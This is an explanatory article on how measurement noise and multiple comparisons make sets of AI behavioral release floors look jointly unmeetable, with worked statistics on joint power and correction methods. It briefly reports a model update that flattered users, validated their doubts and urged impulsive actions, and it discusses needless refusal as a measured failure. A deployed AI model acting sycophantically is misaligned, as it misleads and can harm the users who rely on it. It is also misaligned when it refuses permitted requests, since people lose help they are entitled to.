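# How Evaluation Noise and Multiple Comparisons Can Make Many Behavioral Floors Look Impossible to Meet Together

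## What a behavioral floor is and how a chance failure can look like a conflict

A behavioral floor is a minimum score that an AI model must reach on one behavior before its developer releases it. Some developers set a maximum violation rate instead, but a maximum of 5% violations is equivalent to a minimum pass rate of 95%. A release gate is the rule that turns the scores on all the floors into a single decision to release the model or block it. These models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To score a model on a behavior, a tester sends it hundreds of prompts, and a grader (a person, a classifier or another language model) marks each answer as acceptable or not.

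The share of acceptable answers only estimates how the model behaves in general, and the estimate can be too low. A model that actually meets a floor can therefore fail the test by chance. When a gate has dozens of floors, several such failures can look like proof that the floors contradict each other.

Developers put floors on behaviors such as compliance with harmful requests, needless refusal, and sycophancy. A request for help in making a weapon is an example of a harmful request. Needless refusal means declining a harmless question because it resembles a harmful one, and sycophancy means giving praise or agreement that the user's work or opinion has not earned. Reducing one of these behaviors can increase another. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests and as badly as possible on needless refusal, so a floor on only one of them is easy to meet in a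 useless way.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 2025, set limits on refusing both too little and too much. The expected results in the appendix on test methods are that a model refuses at least 95% of the questions it must refuse and at most 5% of those it must answer, with at least 300 questions of each kind. The main text also requires that at least 90% of sampled output be free of 31 listed types of risk. Under the appendix, a model's output is non-compliant if it misses even one expected result.

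Companies have published their own floors. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, made deployment conditional on an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry queries. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect the following June is less mechanical. It describes a final decision based on an overall judgment of the evidence, including how reliable the evaluation methods were.

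The list of behaviors that can stop a release has also grown. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users until the spring of 2025, and the company used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress. It then committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even where it had only proxy measurements or qualitative signals.

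### Absolute floors and floors relative to the incumbent

An absolute floor is a fixed number, like the 95% in the Chinese standard, and it stays the same whichever model comes up for release. A relative floor compares the candidate, the new model under test, with the incumbent, the deployed model that it would replace. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, write the condition as

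$$q_s(\theta) - q_s(\theta_0) \ge -\varepsilon_s \quad \text{for every } s,$$

where $q_s(\theta)$ is the candidate's true average score on item $s$, $q_s(\theta_0)$ is the incumbent's, and $\varepsilon_s$ is a tolerance that the developer fixes in advance. Their items are "slices" of use, such as languages or customer groups, but the condition has the same form for behaviors. If the incumbent truly scores 96% and the tolerance is 1 percentage point, the candidate has to reach 95%.

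Nothing guarantees that any model meets a given list of absolute floors, but the incumbent always meets a list of relative floors because it differs from itself by exactly zero. As long as the developer keeps the incumbent, relative floors therefore cannot be jointly infeasible in the strict sense (that no available model truly meets them all), though there may be no improved model that meets them. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a tester generates fresh answers from the incumbent and compares them with its earlier answers, the two scores may differ, so even an unchanged model can appear to have got worse.

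A relative floor lets a new model keep the incumbent's faults. A tolerance of 1 point per release also lets scores fall 5 points over five releases, unless the developer keeps comparing new models with the same older one.

*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, combines the two approaches in one grading scale. MLCommons designed the scale partly for people who need a yes-or-no answer on whether to release a system. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a violation rate of no more than 0.1%, whatever other systems achieve. The other grades depend on the ratio of a system's violation rate to a reference rate, which MLCommons derives from the two best-scoring small models with relatively open weights. A system with at most half the reference rate gets "Very Good", and one with between half and one and a half times that rate gets "Good". Although the reference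 is not anyone's incumbent system, it moves in a similar way, so the same violation rate gets a lower grade as small open models improve.

### True score, measured score and standard error

The true score is the score a model would get on unlimited test cases with a correct grader. Slack is how far the true score lies above the floor. Nobody observes either. The tester sees only the measured score, which is the share of acceptable answers on the prompts used.

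In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from an unlimited population of possible prompts. He splits the score on each prompt into the model's average over many attempts at that prompt and a random remainder, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The measured score can therefore be too low because the draw contains unusually hard prompts or because the model happens to give some of its worse answers. Running the same prompts again and averaging the results reduces only the second kind of error.

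The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the value that unlimited repetition of the measurement would give. For answers marked simply pass or fail, with a true pass rate $p$ and $n$ independently drawn prompts, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The tester does not know $p$, so they use the measured rate instead. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. The formula does not account for consistent grading errors. If the grader wrongly fails one kind of answer every time, the measured rate will converge to the wrong value with unlimited repetition, and the standard error can still be tiny.

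A one-sided confidence bound uses the standard error to estimate how low or how high the true score might be. The lower 95% bound is roughly the measured score minus 1.645 standard errors, and across many tests the true score would be above this bound about 95% of the time. The upper bound is the measured score plus the same amount. Suppose that 378 of 400 answers pass, for a measured score of 94.5%. The standard error is then about 1.14 points, the lower bound is 92.6%, and the upper bound is 96.4%. A floor of 95% lies between the two bounds, so the data are consistent with a true score somewhat below the floor or somewhat above it.

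This approximation breaks down near 0% and 100%. If a model commits no violations in 400 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the violation rate is known exactly. An exact calculation gives an upper 95% bound of about 0.75% on the violation rate, more than seven times the 0.1% that *AILuminate* requires for its top grade.

A relative floor compares two measured scores, and both are noisy. If two models have true rates of 96% and each is tested on its own set of 400 prompts, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.4 points. A paired comparison, which scores both models on the same prompts and analyzes the difference on each prompt, usually reduces this error. Miller shows that this happens because the models tend to do well or badly on the same prompts. OpenAI used a paired test in its documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant, where "comparable"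 to the previous production model means that the test found no statistically significant difference.

### A gate with 40 floors

For example, a gate might have 40 floors, each requiring a pass rate of 95% and tested with 400 prompts. If the candidate's true pass rate is 96% on all 40 behaviors, it meets every floor by 1 percentage point.

Its standard error on any one floor is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{400}} \approx 0.0098,$$

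or about 1 percentage point, practically the same size as the slack. In whole prompts, the candidate needs 380 passes out of 400. It can expect 384, and the count typically strays from that figure by about 4. On a given floor it falls short of 380 in roughly 13% of tests, about one in eight, and the chance that it falls short somewhere among the 40 is far higher.

These figures are close to those used in practice. The refusal threshold in the Chinese standard and xAI's ceiling on restricted queries both amount to a 95% pass rate. The Chinese appendix sets a minimum of 300 questions. With that many, the measured refusal rate of a model whose true rate was 96% would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

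### Three claims about a failed floor

When a candidate fails a floor, people may conclude any of these from it:

- The measurement fell below the floor.
- The model truly violates the floor, meaning that its true score lies below it.
- No available model can meet all the floors, meaning that they are jointly infeasible.

A failed measurement shows that a model scored below a floor on one particular set of prompts and answers. Concluding that the model truly violates the floor takes more evidence, and concluding that no available model can meet all the floors together takes more still.

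A failed test is evidence that a model truly violates a floor, but the probability of a violation also depends on how common bad candidates are. In the 40-floor gate, a model with a true rate of 96% fails a given floor in about 13% of tests. A worse model, with a true rate of 94%, fails it in about 77%, or about six times as often. If nine in ten candidates have a true rate of 96% on this behavior and one in ten has 94%, then out of 1,000 candidates, about 115 of the good ones and 77 of the bad ones fail. About 60% of the failures therefore come from models that meet the floor. With a different mix of candidates, most failures could easily come from models that violate it.

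Showing that the floors are jointly infeasible is harder still. A proven violation shows only that one model misses one floor, and another model may meet them all. Even if every candidate so far has failed at least one floor, the floors may still be feasible together, since each failure may be due to chance. In the 40-floor gate, one model truly meets every floor by construction, so the floors are jointly feasible and any test result that suggests otherwise is misleading. Apparent infeasibility is the false impression, produced by measurement error, that no model can meet all the floors.

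A chance failure looks most like a conflict when it follows retraining. Suppose a model scores 94.5% on avoiding needless refusals, which is below the floor. Its developer retrains it to refuse less, and the new version passes that floor but fails the one for declining harmful requests, with a score of 94.3%. Both versions could have true rates of 96% on both behaviors and produce these scores through two unlucky samples in a row. The retraining would then have changed nothing that the floors measure. But the developer would naturally conclude that fixing one fault caused the other, because the two behaviors do conflict at the extreme.

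A set of floors can look impossible to meet together for three reasons. The first is sampling variation, because chance affects which prompts the tester draws and which answers the model gives. *AILuminate* lists both among its main causes of uncertainty. The second is grader error, when the grader marks answers wrongly. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's low score in its hate category came from requests to translate text, which OpenAI's policies allow. The third is the number of floors checked, which compounds the other two because each additional floor gives a sound model another chance to fail.

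### False release and false block, and who pays for them

A gate can release a model that truly violates a floor (a false release) or block one that truly meets every floor (a false block). Industrial testing has long named the same two errors after whoever bears the loss. ISO/IEC (2012), a guide to measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment, calls the risk of accepting a non-conforming item the consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a conforming item the producer's risk.

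A false release mostly harms users, along with third parties whom the model's conduct affects. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o shows the kind of harm involved. The updated model flattered its users, and OpenAI reported that it also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on April 25 and began a full rollback on April 28, which took about 24 hours. Measurement noise did not cause this failure, because OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and so, strictly speaking, no floor for the model to violate. The tests that did exist generally looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favorable reactions of users who had tried it.

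A false block delays the release and leads the developer to do further testing and retraining that the model did not need. Meanwhile, users keep the incumbent, with any faults the candidate would have corrected. If the developer mistakes the block for proof of a conflict, it may also lower a floor that the candidate already met, and the lower floor will still apply when a worse candidate is tested.

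## How often a model that meets every floor fails at least one

The simplest way to apply a floor is to pass a candidate if its measured score is at or above the floor and fail it otherwise. This point-estimate rule treats the measured score as the true score. Joint power is the probability that a candidate whose true scores meet every floor passes the whole gate. It depends on how far the true scores are above the floors, on the standard errors, and on how strongly the errors on different floors are correlated.

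### The product formula

Suppose that floor number $s$ is set at $f_s$ and that the candidate's true score on it is $q_s$, so that its slack is $q_s - f_s$. With a few hundred prompts, the error in the measured score roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) centered on zero, with standard error $SE_s$. The candidate fails only if the error is negative and larger than the slack. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the probability of passing is

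$$\Phi\left(\frac{q_s - f_s}{SE_s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normally distributed error comes out below $x$ standard errors. A candidate with no slack passes half the time. With slack of one standard error it passes 84% of the time, with two 97.7%, and with three 99.87%.

If the tester draws separate prompts for each floor, an unlucky draw on one floor makes an unlucky draw on another no more likely. The errors are then independent, and the probabilities multiply. For a gate with $K$ floors,

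$$P(\text{all floors pass}) = \prod_{s=1}^{K} \Phi\left(\frac{q_s - f_s}{SE_s}\right).$$

Zhang and colleagues give the same product for relative floors. The slack is then the candidate's true change from the incumbent plus the tolerance, and the standard error is for the difference between the two models.

The chance of succeeding on every outcome falls quickly as independent outcomes are added. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient*, a paper on clinical trials, gives the example of a trial that has to succeed on two independent outcomes. If the chance of success is 80% on each, the chance of success on both is 64%. With ten such outcomes, the chance of succeeding on all of them would be about 11%.

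### The 40-floor gate in numbers

In the earlier example of a 40-floor gate, the candidate's true rate is 96%, and each floor is set at 95% and tested with 400 prompts. The slack is 1.02 standard errors, so the formula gives a pass probability of 84.6% per floor. The exact binomial calculation, which counts whole prompts, gives 87.3%. The difference arises mainly because a candidate with exactly 380 passes still meets the floor. This happens 5.6% of the time, and the smooth curve includes only about half of those cases.

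The probability of passing all 40 floors is then $0.873^{40}$, or about 0.43% (0.13% by the normal formula). The candidate actually meets every floor, yet the gate blocks it more than 99% of the time. On average it fails five floors by the exact calculation and six by the normal formula, and it fails at least three about 90% of the time.

If ten candidates had the same true rates and the developer tested each on fresh prompts, there would be a 96% chance that all ten failed the gate. The developer would need about 160 such candidates for an even chance that at least one passed. When the developer tests the same unchanged model twice on fresh prompts, an average of four or five of the first test's failures disappear in the second, and about as many new ones appear.

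With 4,000 prompts per floor, the standard error falls to 0.31 points, so the same one-point slack equals 3.2 standard errors. The candidate then fails a given floor about once in 1,270 tests and has a 96.9% chance of passing all 40.

### The effective floor

A developer who cannot run more prompts can try to build a model whose true pass rates are further above the floors. The table shows exact binomial results for 40 independent floors of 95%, each tested with 400 prompts.

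| True pass rate on every behavior | Chance of passing one floor | Chance of passing all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 56% | less than 1 in 10 billion |
| 96% | 87.3% | 0.43% |
| 97% | 98.95% | 66% |
| 97.5% | 99.86% | 95% |
| 98% | 99.99% | 99.7% |

A model whose true rates are exactly at the written floor has practically no chance of passing every floor at once. Almost all of the rise in that chance happens between true rates of 96% and 97.5%.

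The calculation also works in reverse. For a 95% chance of passing all 40 floors, the candidate needs a probability of $0.95^{1/40}$, or 99.87%, on each one. That corresponds to slack of about 3.02 standard errors, so the true rate $p$ has to satisfy

$$p = 0.95 + 3.02\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{400}}.$$

The solution is about 97.4%. The exact binomial calculation gives 97.5%, since a model with a true rate of 97.4% has only about a 92% chance of passing the whole gate.

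This true rate is the effective floor, the level a model has to reach to pass reliably. The written rule allows violations in 5% of answers, but a developer who wants to be 95% sure of a release has to keep them to about 2.5%. With a single floor, the effective floor would be 96.5%, and with 40 floors and 4,000 prompts each, it would be just under 96%. The effective floor therefore depends on the number of floors and the size of the test as well as the written rule.

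The gap between the written and effective floors matters most when behaviors trade off against each other. A model might be able to reach 95% on both harmful requests and needless refusal, but not 97.5% on both. A model could then meet both written floors, but no available model could pass the gate reliably. The trade-off is real, but the developer runs into it only because the test is noisy and the model needs a margin above the written floors. A larger test would remove the difficulty without changing the floors.

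### A bound that shrinks exponentially

The product formula requires the slack and standard error on every floor. Zhang and colleagues derive a simpler bound that requires only a count of the tight floors. Suppose that a candidate meets all its floors and that on at least $m$ of them its slack is at most $B$ standard errors. Then

$$P(\text{all floors pass}) \le \Phi(B)^m.$$

Since $\Phi$ is increasing, each of the $m$ tight floors contributes a factor of at most $\Phi(B)$ to the product. Every other floor contributes a factor of at most 1, so leaving those floors out cannot make the product smaller.

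If a fixed share of the floors is tight, the bound falls exponentially with the number of floors in the gate. If half the floors are within one standard error, the bound is about 3.2% for a gate of 40 floors and 0.1% for 80.

The bound assumes a single fixed candidate and errors that are independent across floors and exactly normally distributed. Real pass counts are not exactly normal. In the 40-floor gate, the bound with $B = 1.02$ is 0.13%, but the exact joint power is higher, at 0.43%. Replacing $\Phi(B)$ with the exact probability of passing one floor, 87.3%, corrects the bound.

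Zhang and colleagues point out that assuming a minimum slack and a maximum variance reverses the inequality. If the candidate has slack of at least $B$ standard errors on every floor, its joint power is at least $\Phi(B)^K$, so it cannot be small when $B$ is large and the number of floors is modest.

For the same reason, the bound does not show that a sound model must fail a gate with many floors. $B$ measures slack in standard errors, so a slack of one point is small with 400 prompts but ample with 4,000. With 4,000 prompts per floor, going from 40 floors to 400 would lower the joint power from 97% to 73%, but using about 45% more prompts per floor would restore it.

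The bound does not cover a candidate that the developer chose by searching through many models, either. Zhang and colleagues also exclude an incumbent compared with its own stored answers, which always passes. With fresh answers, the incumbent can fail. If its true rate is 96% on each of 40 behaviors, the tolerance is one point, and the tester scores it twice on separate sets of 400 prompts, it passes all 40 comparisons with itself in roughly one gate out of 10,000.

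### Floors near the threshold carry almost all the risk

The number $m$ in the bound counts only tight floors, because floors with plenty of slack hardly affect the result. If the candidate has a true rate of 96% on only 5 of the 40 behaviors and 98% on the other 35, the 5 tight floors alone give a joint power of 50.6%. Adding the other 35 lowers it to 50.5%.

The probability of failing a floor falls very fast as slack grows, from 16% with slack of one standard error to 0.13% with slack of three. Almost 120 floors with slack of three standard errors therefore add as many expected failures as one floor with slack of one.

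The number of floors in a gate is therefore a poor predictor of how often it blocks sound models. A model can have a good chance of passing a gate with 200 floors if it clears 195 of them easily. If it clears every floor only narrowly, even a gate with 20 floors can block it almost every time. With a true rate of 96% on each of 20 floors, a model has only a 6.6% chance of passing them all. The risk also depends on the model as well as the gate, because a new candidate with a different profile can be close to different floors.

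### Bounds that hold under any dependence

If the tester grades each answer for several behaviors, or uses one grader for all of them, the errors may not be independent. Two limits hold anyway. If $a_s$ is the probability of failing floor $s$, then

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \sum_s a_s\right) \;\le\; P(\text{all floors pass}) \;\le\; \min_s (1 - a_s).$$

The lower limit holds because the probability of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the separate failure probabilities. The upper limit holds because a candidate cannot pass all the floors more often than it passes the hardest one. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) uses the same kind of reasoning for product changes at Spotify and finds that when every safeguard must pass, the test of each one needs more statistical power.

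With two floors and a 10% failure probability on each, the joint power is 90% if the failures always coincide, 80% if they never do, and 81% if they are independent, so independence is close to the worst case. It is also close for the 40-floor gate with 4,000 prompts, where the joint power is 96.8% in the worst case, 99.9% in the best, and 96.9% under independence. When all the failure probabilities are this small, the tester hardly needs to know how the errors depend on each other.

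With 400 prompts, the limits barely narrow down the joint power. The failure probabilities add up to 5.1, so the lower limit is zero, and the upper limit is 87.3%. Where the joint power falls in that range depends on how the results for different floors are related.

### Why positive correlation helps

Dependence between floor results changes how failures are spread over repeated tests, but not their average number, which is 5.1 per test in the 40-floor gate. A gate that requires every floor blocks a candidate whether it fails one floor or fifteen. A sound model is therefore more likely to pass if its failures cluster in fewer tests, because more tests then have no failures.

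*Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026), a mathematics paper, explains that by Slepian's inequality, raising the correlations between normal variables while keeping their variances fixed never lowers the probability that they all exceed a threshold. So if evaluation errors are normal, making them more correlated can't reduce a model's chance of meeting every floor, as long as its chance of meeting each one stays the same. An overly strict grader that marks down every behavior also makes the errors move together, but it lowers the chance of meeting each floor, so a sound model is usually less likely to meet them all.

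Correlation between tests can make a good model much more likely to pass them all. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) treats each test result as the sum of a factor shared by all the tests and a part specific to that test. If each of 20 tests wrongly fails a good model 5% of the time, the model passes all 20 with a probability of 35.8% when the tests are independent and 55.5% when their underlying scores have a correlation of 0.3. With the same statistical model, a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint power in the 40-floor gate from 0.43% to about 16%.

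However, Pollanen's tests all measure one underlying quality, and the factor they share varies between candidates. For a single candidate with fixed true scores, the errors can be correlated only through how the scores are measured, for example when tests share prompts. A developer who tests each behavior on its own prompts should not count on a correlation of 0.3.

The joint power cannot exceed the pass probability on the hardest floor, however strongly the results are correlated. *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* simulated trials with two outcomes whose correlation was 0.4. The trials detected the effect on one outcome 87% of the time and on the other 51%. They detected both effects 47% of the time, slightly more than the 44% expected if the outcomes were independent and less than the limit of 51%. A tester who knows the correlations can calculate the joint power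 from a multivariate normal distribution, as *A non-parametric approach for estimating the correlation between log-rank test statistics* (2026) does for a planned drug trial with four outcomes.

Correlation also slows the decline in joint power as more tests are added to a gate, but does not stop it. Pollanen proves that if each added test has the same chance of wrongly failing a good model, joint power tends to zero at any correlation below 1. This is because each result still varies partly independently of the others, so every new test adds another chance of a wrong failure. With 74 tests and a correlation of 0.3, 30% of good models pass the gate, compared with about 2% if the tests are independent.

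Allowing some failures would prevent the decline. In Pollanen's calculations for 20 independent tests, a rule that requires only 15 passes keeps practically every good model. But he warns that such a rule suits several noisy tests of one requirement, not requirements that are each mandatory, as behavioral floors are.

### When errors move in opposite directions

Negative correlation spreads failures over more tests, so fewer tests have none. Probability theorists call a strong form of negative correlation "negative association". For pass-or-fail results with this property, the inequality in *The Pólya Web* (2026) implies that joint power is at most the product of the separate pass probabilities.

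A model can fail at least one floor more often than independence would predict when a tester sorts the same answers into mutually exclusive categories. *Bounded size biased couplings, log concave distributions and concentration of measure* (2014) notes that the events in which each category reaches its minimum count are then negatively associated. Suppose a tester sorts a model's answers to 400 ambiguous requests into direct answers and clarifying questions, and requires at least 48% of each. A model that truly gives each kind half the time has an 80% chance of meeting each minimum. If the two results were independent, it would have a 64% chance of meeting both, but the actual chance is 60% because every extra direct answer means one fewer clarifying question.

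The effect is much weaker for rare violations. If two kinds of violation never occur in the same answer and each has a true rate of 4%, the correlation between their counts is only about −0.04. Shifts in grading could matter more. If a grader counts more hedged answers as refusals in one round of testing than in another, the score on harmful requests goes up and the score on needless refusal goes down. These errors move the scores in the same directions as a real increase in the model's caution would.

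## Three pass rules and the corrections each one needs

The point-estimate rule ignores how noisy a measured score is. Two other rules take the standard error into account, but in opposite directions. The no-detected-harm rule passes a floor unless the upper confidence bound lies below it, and the non-inferiority rule passes a floor only if the lower confidence bound is at or above it. For a relative floor, Zhang and colleagues write the three rules as

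$$\text{point estimate:}\quad \hat D \ge -\varepsilon$$

$$\text{no detected harm:}\quad \hat D + z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$$

$$\text{non-inferiority:}\quad \hat D - z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat D$ is the candidate's measured change from the incumbent, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, $\sigma$ is the standard error of $\hat D$, and $z$ is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. For an absolute floor, the measured score replaces $\hat D$ and the floor replaces $-\varepsilon$.

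### What each rule does with a bad candidate

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the candidate's true change is −0.20, a drop four times the tolerance of 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the candidate passes if its measured change is at least −0.05 − 0.1645, or about −0.21. This threshold is slightly below the true change, so the candidate passes with a probability of about 0.558. Under the non-inferiority rule, it needs a measured change of at least +0.11, more than three standard errors above the true change, and passes with a probability of about 0.0008. Under the point-estimate rule, the probability is about 0.067.

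Under the no-detected-harm rule, a smaller test makes a bad candidate more likely to pass. If the tester in this example used a quarter as many prompts, the standard error would double and the candidate would pass 81% of the time. With four times as many prompts, it would pass 9% of the time. Under the non-inferiority rule, as long as the confidence bound is accurate, a candidate that violates the floor passes at most 5% of the time, however small the test is.

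The table applies the rules to a single absolute floor of 95% tested with 400 prompts, using exact binomial tests at the 5% level.

| Rule | Passes needed out of 400 | Chance of passing with a true rate of 96% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected harm | 373 | 99.7% | 77% |
| Point estimate | 380 | 87% | 23% |
| Non-inferiority | 388 | 19% | 0.4% |

None of the rules separates the two models well, because 400 prompts are too few to distinguish 96% from 94% reliably. Choosing a different rule only exchanges false blocks for false releases.

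The point-estimate rule can work well when candidates score far above the thresholds. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for applications built on language models, with fixed thresholds such as 80% for task success. Earlier runs had scored about 92–95%, and that margin of 12 to 15 points was enough to prevent spurious rollbacks in 38 runs. A margin of one point would not give a candidate the same protection.

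### Family-wise error, Bonferroni, Holm and the false discovery rate

A statistical test measures the evidence against a claim, called the null hypothesis. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the null hypothesis is that the candidate meets the floor. Under the non-inferiority rule, it is that the candidate violates the floor. The p-value is the probability that a model exactly at the floor would get a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the candidate's. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at most the significance level $\alpha$, which is usually 5%.

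The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a set of tests. It grows quickly with the number of tests. If 40 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false rejection, the chance of at least one is 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests, so with $\alpha = 5\%$ and 40 floors, each test uses a level of 0.125%. The error probabilities then add up to at most 5%, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below that level whether or not the tests are independent.

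Holm's correction gives the same guarantee but rejects more hypotheses. The tester sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $\alpha/M$, the next with $\alpha/(M-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. *StepCOPS* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate language models with a guaranteed minimum score, used Holm's correction in place of Bonferroni's. It certified higher floors and less often ended without certifying any candidate. Schultzberg and colleagues still prefer Bonferroni for product experiments at Spotify, because the confidence intervals that go with Holm's method are harder to explain and sometimes unbounded.

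The false discovery rate is the expected share of rejections that are false. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/M$ and rejects the null hypotheses with the $k$ smallest p-values. The procedure tolerates some false rejections if enough others are true. People often confuse the false discovery rate with the ordinary false positive rate. *Why Spotify Is Not Using Bayesian A/B Testing* (2026) gives an example: vendors claim that Bayesian methods handle multiple metrics automatically, but the error that a suitable Bayesian method can limit without an explicit correction is the false discovery rate.

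Suppose tests for harm on four floors give p-values of 0.005, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. At the 5% level, Bonferroni flags one violation, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg three. Bonferroni and Holm suit a tester who wants to publish a list of violated floors with at most a 5% risk that any entry is wrong. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an engineer who wants a list of floors to investigate and can tolerate a few false leads.

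A release gate tests whether the candidate meets every floor. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that the familiar corrections for multiple comparisons implicitly assume that a company ships a change if any metric improves. They limit the errors of that rule, but a gate that requires every floor to be met is subject to different errors.

### Bonferroni makes a no-detected-harm gate looser

A no-detected-harm gate blocks a candidate if any test detects harm, so each extra floor adds another chance that a false alarm will block a sound candidate. A Bonferroni correction keeps the overall probability of such a block at or below 5%, which may well be what the developer wants.

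But the correction also makes harm harder to detect. With 40 floors, $z$ rises from 1.645 to 3.02, which moves the upper confidence bound further from the measured score. On a floor of 95% tested with 400 prompts, the candidate needs 366 passes instead of 373. The chance of passing that floor rises from 77% to 98% for a model with a true rate of 94%, and from 1.5% to 18% for a model with a true rate of 90%, which commits twice as many violations as the floor allows. If the floor in the example from Zhang and colleagues were one of 40, the correction would raise the bad candidate's chance of passing it from 56% to 94%.

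A developer who adds floors to such a gate to be more careful therefore weakens the check on every existing floor.

Holm's method would block the same candidates as Bonferroni, because its first step also compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/40$. The two methods differ only in how many violated floors they name. Benjamini–Hochberg would detect slightly more bad candidates, because several moderately low scores can together trigger a block. It would also limit false blocks to 5% if the errors on different floors are independent or positively correlated. This is because every alarm is false for a model that meets every floor, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. None of these corrections limits the probability of a false release.

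### The intersection-union test

Under the non-inferiority rule, the tester can test every floor at the full 5% level, no matter how many floors there are. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, gave the general result for products that must meet several standards at once. His example was upholstery fabric, for which an American industry specification listed nine standards, including breaking strength, colorfastness and flammability. He proposed testing each property separately at level $\alpha$ and accepting the fabric only if it passed every test.

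The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the candidate truly violates at least one floor, and pick one that it violates, $s^*$. The gate releases the candidate only if it passes every floor, which includes $s^*$. Therefore

$$P(\text{release}) \;\le\; P(\text{pass floor } s^*) \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The second inequality holds because the test on $s^*$ passes a violating model with probability at most $\alpha$. The other floors can only lower the probability of release, since the model must pass them too. The errors on different floors don't need to be independent.

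Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is a union because the candidate is unacceptable if it violates any floor. The gate rejects the null hypothesis only in the intersection of the separate rejections, when every test passes. A union-intersection test rejects if any single test does. The names are easy to mix up, and Berger had to correct readers of a statistics blog who had attributed the wrong one to him. He explained in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) that the union-intersection test is the one that needs a smaller level for each individual test.

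The tester cannot generally raise the level above $\alpha$ either. Berger showed that the worst case is a product that just misses one standard and is excellent on all the others. Only the test on that standard is likely to reject it, so its chance of acceptance is close to $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ = 5%, a candidate that narrowly violates two floors with independent errors has at most a 0.25% chance of acceptance.

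Berger also used a 1952 result by Erich Lehmann to show that, under stricter conditions, this test has the lowest producer's risk of any test at the same level in which a higher measured score never turns a pass into a failure. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, later constructed a more powerful test at the same level for normally distributed measurements. Where Lehmann's conditions hold, any more powerful test at the same level must sometimes block a candidate that it would have released with a lower score on some floor, which a developer would find hard to defend.

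A Bonferroni correction is valid but unnecessary in a non-inferiority gate. With 40 floors, it raises the requirement on each floor from 388 passes out of 400 to 393 and lowers the limit on false releases from 5% to 0.125%. A developer might want a limit that low, but the number of floors doesn't justify it. Benjamini–Hochberg gives the same result as the uncorrected gate here, because it certifies all 40 floors exactly when the largest p-value is at most 5%.

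Machine-learning researchers already use the all-must-pass test. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) accepts a training method for image generators as non-inferior only if its lower bound is above the margin on each of two benchmarks, and it does not correct for testing more than once.

The guarantee covers only the joint decision. Zhang and colleagues note that it does not ensure that all the separate confidence bounds are correct at once. If a candidate fails the gate and its developer advertises the floors it did pass, the family-wise problem returns. A model that falls just short of all 40 floors could still be expected to pass one or two by chance. Selecting among many candidates on the same test data also requires a correction, based on the number of candidates rather than floors.

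### The correction belongs to power

A sound candidate has many chances to fail an all-must-pass gate, so the correction for the number of floors applies to each test's power rather than its significance level. Schultzberg and colleagues prove this for guardrail metrics, measures that a product change must not worsen by more than a set margin. If a company tests each of $G$ guardrails at level $\alpha$ and plans each test to have power $1-\beta/G$, the probability of wrongly shipping the change is at most $\alpha$ and the probability of wrongly holding it back is at most $\beta$. The second bound holds because a sound change fails each test with probability at most $\beta/G$, and these $G$ probabilities add up to at most $\beta$.

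Without this correction, joint power falls as it does in a clinical trial with many outcomes. If guardrails are independent and each has 80% power, ten will all pass less than 11% of the time, and 40 will all pass about 0.01% of the time.

Under Spotify's full rule, the company ships a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly, every guardrail is significantly non-inferior, no metric deteriorates significantly, and no check on the quality of the experiment fails. Each of the $S$ success metrics adds a chance of a false success, so each is tested at level $\alpha/S$, while the guardrails keep the full $\alpha$. Because a good change must meet the success requirement as well as pass the $G$ guardrails, all these tests need power $1-\beta/(G+1)$.

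The deterioration and quality tests add a few more chances to hold back a good change. If they have a combined false-alarm rate of $\alpha_-$, the permitted failure rate for each of the other tests falls to

$$\beta^* = \frac{\beta-\alpha_-}{(1-\alpha_-)(G+1)}.$$

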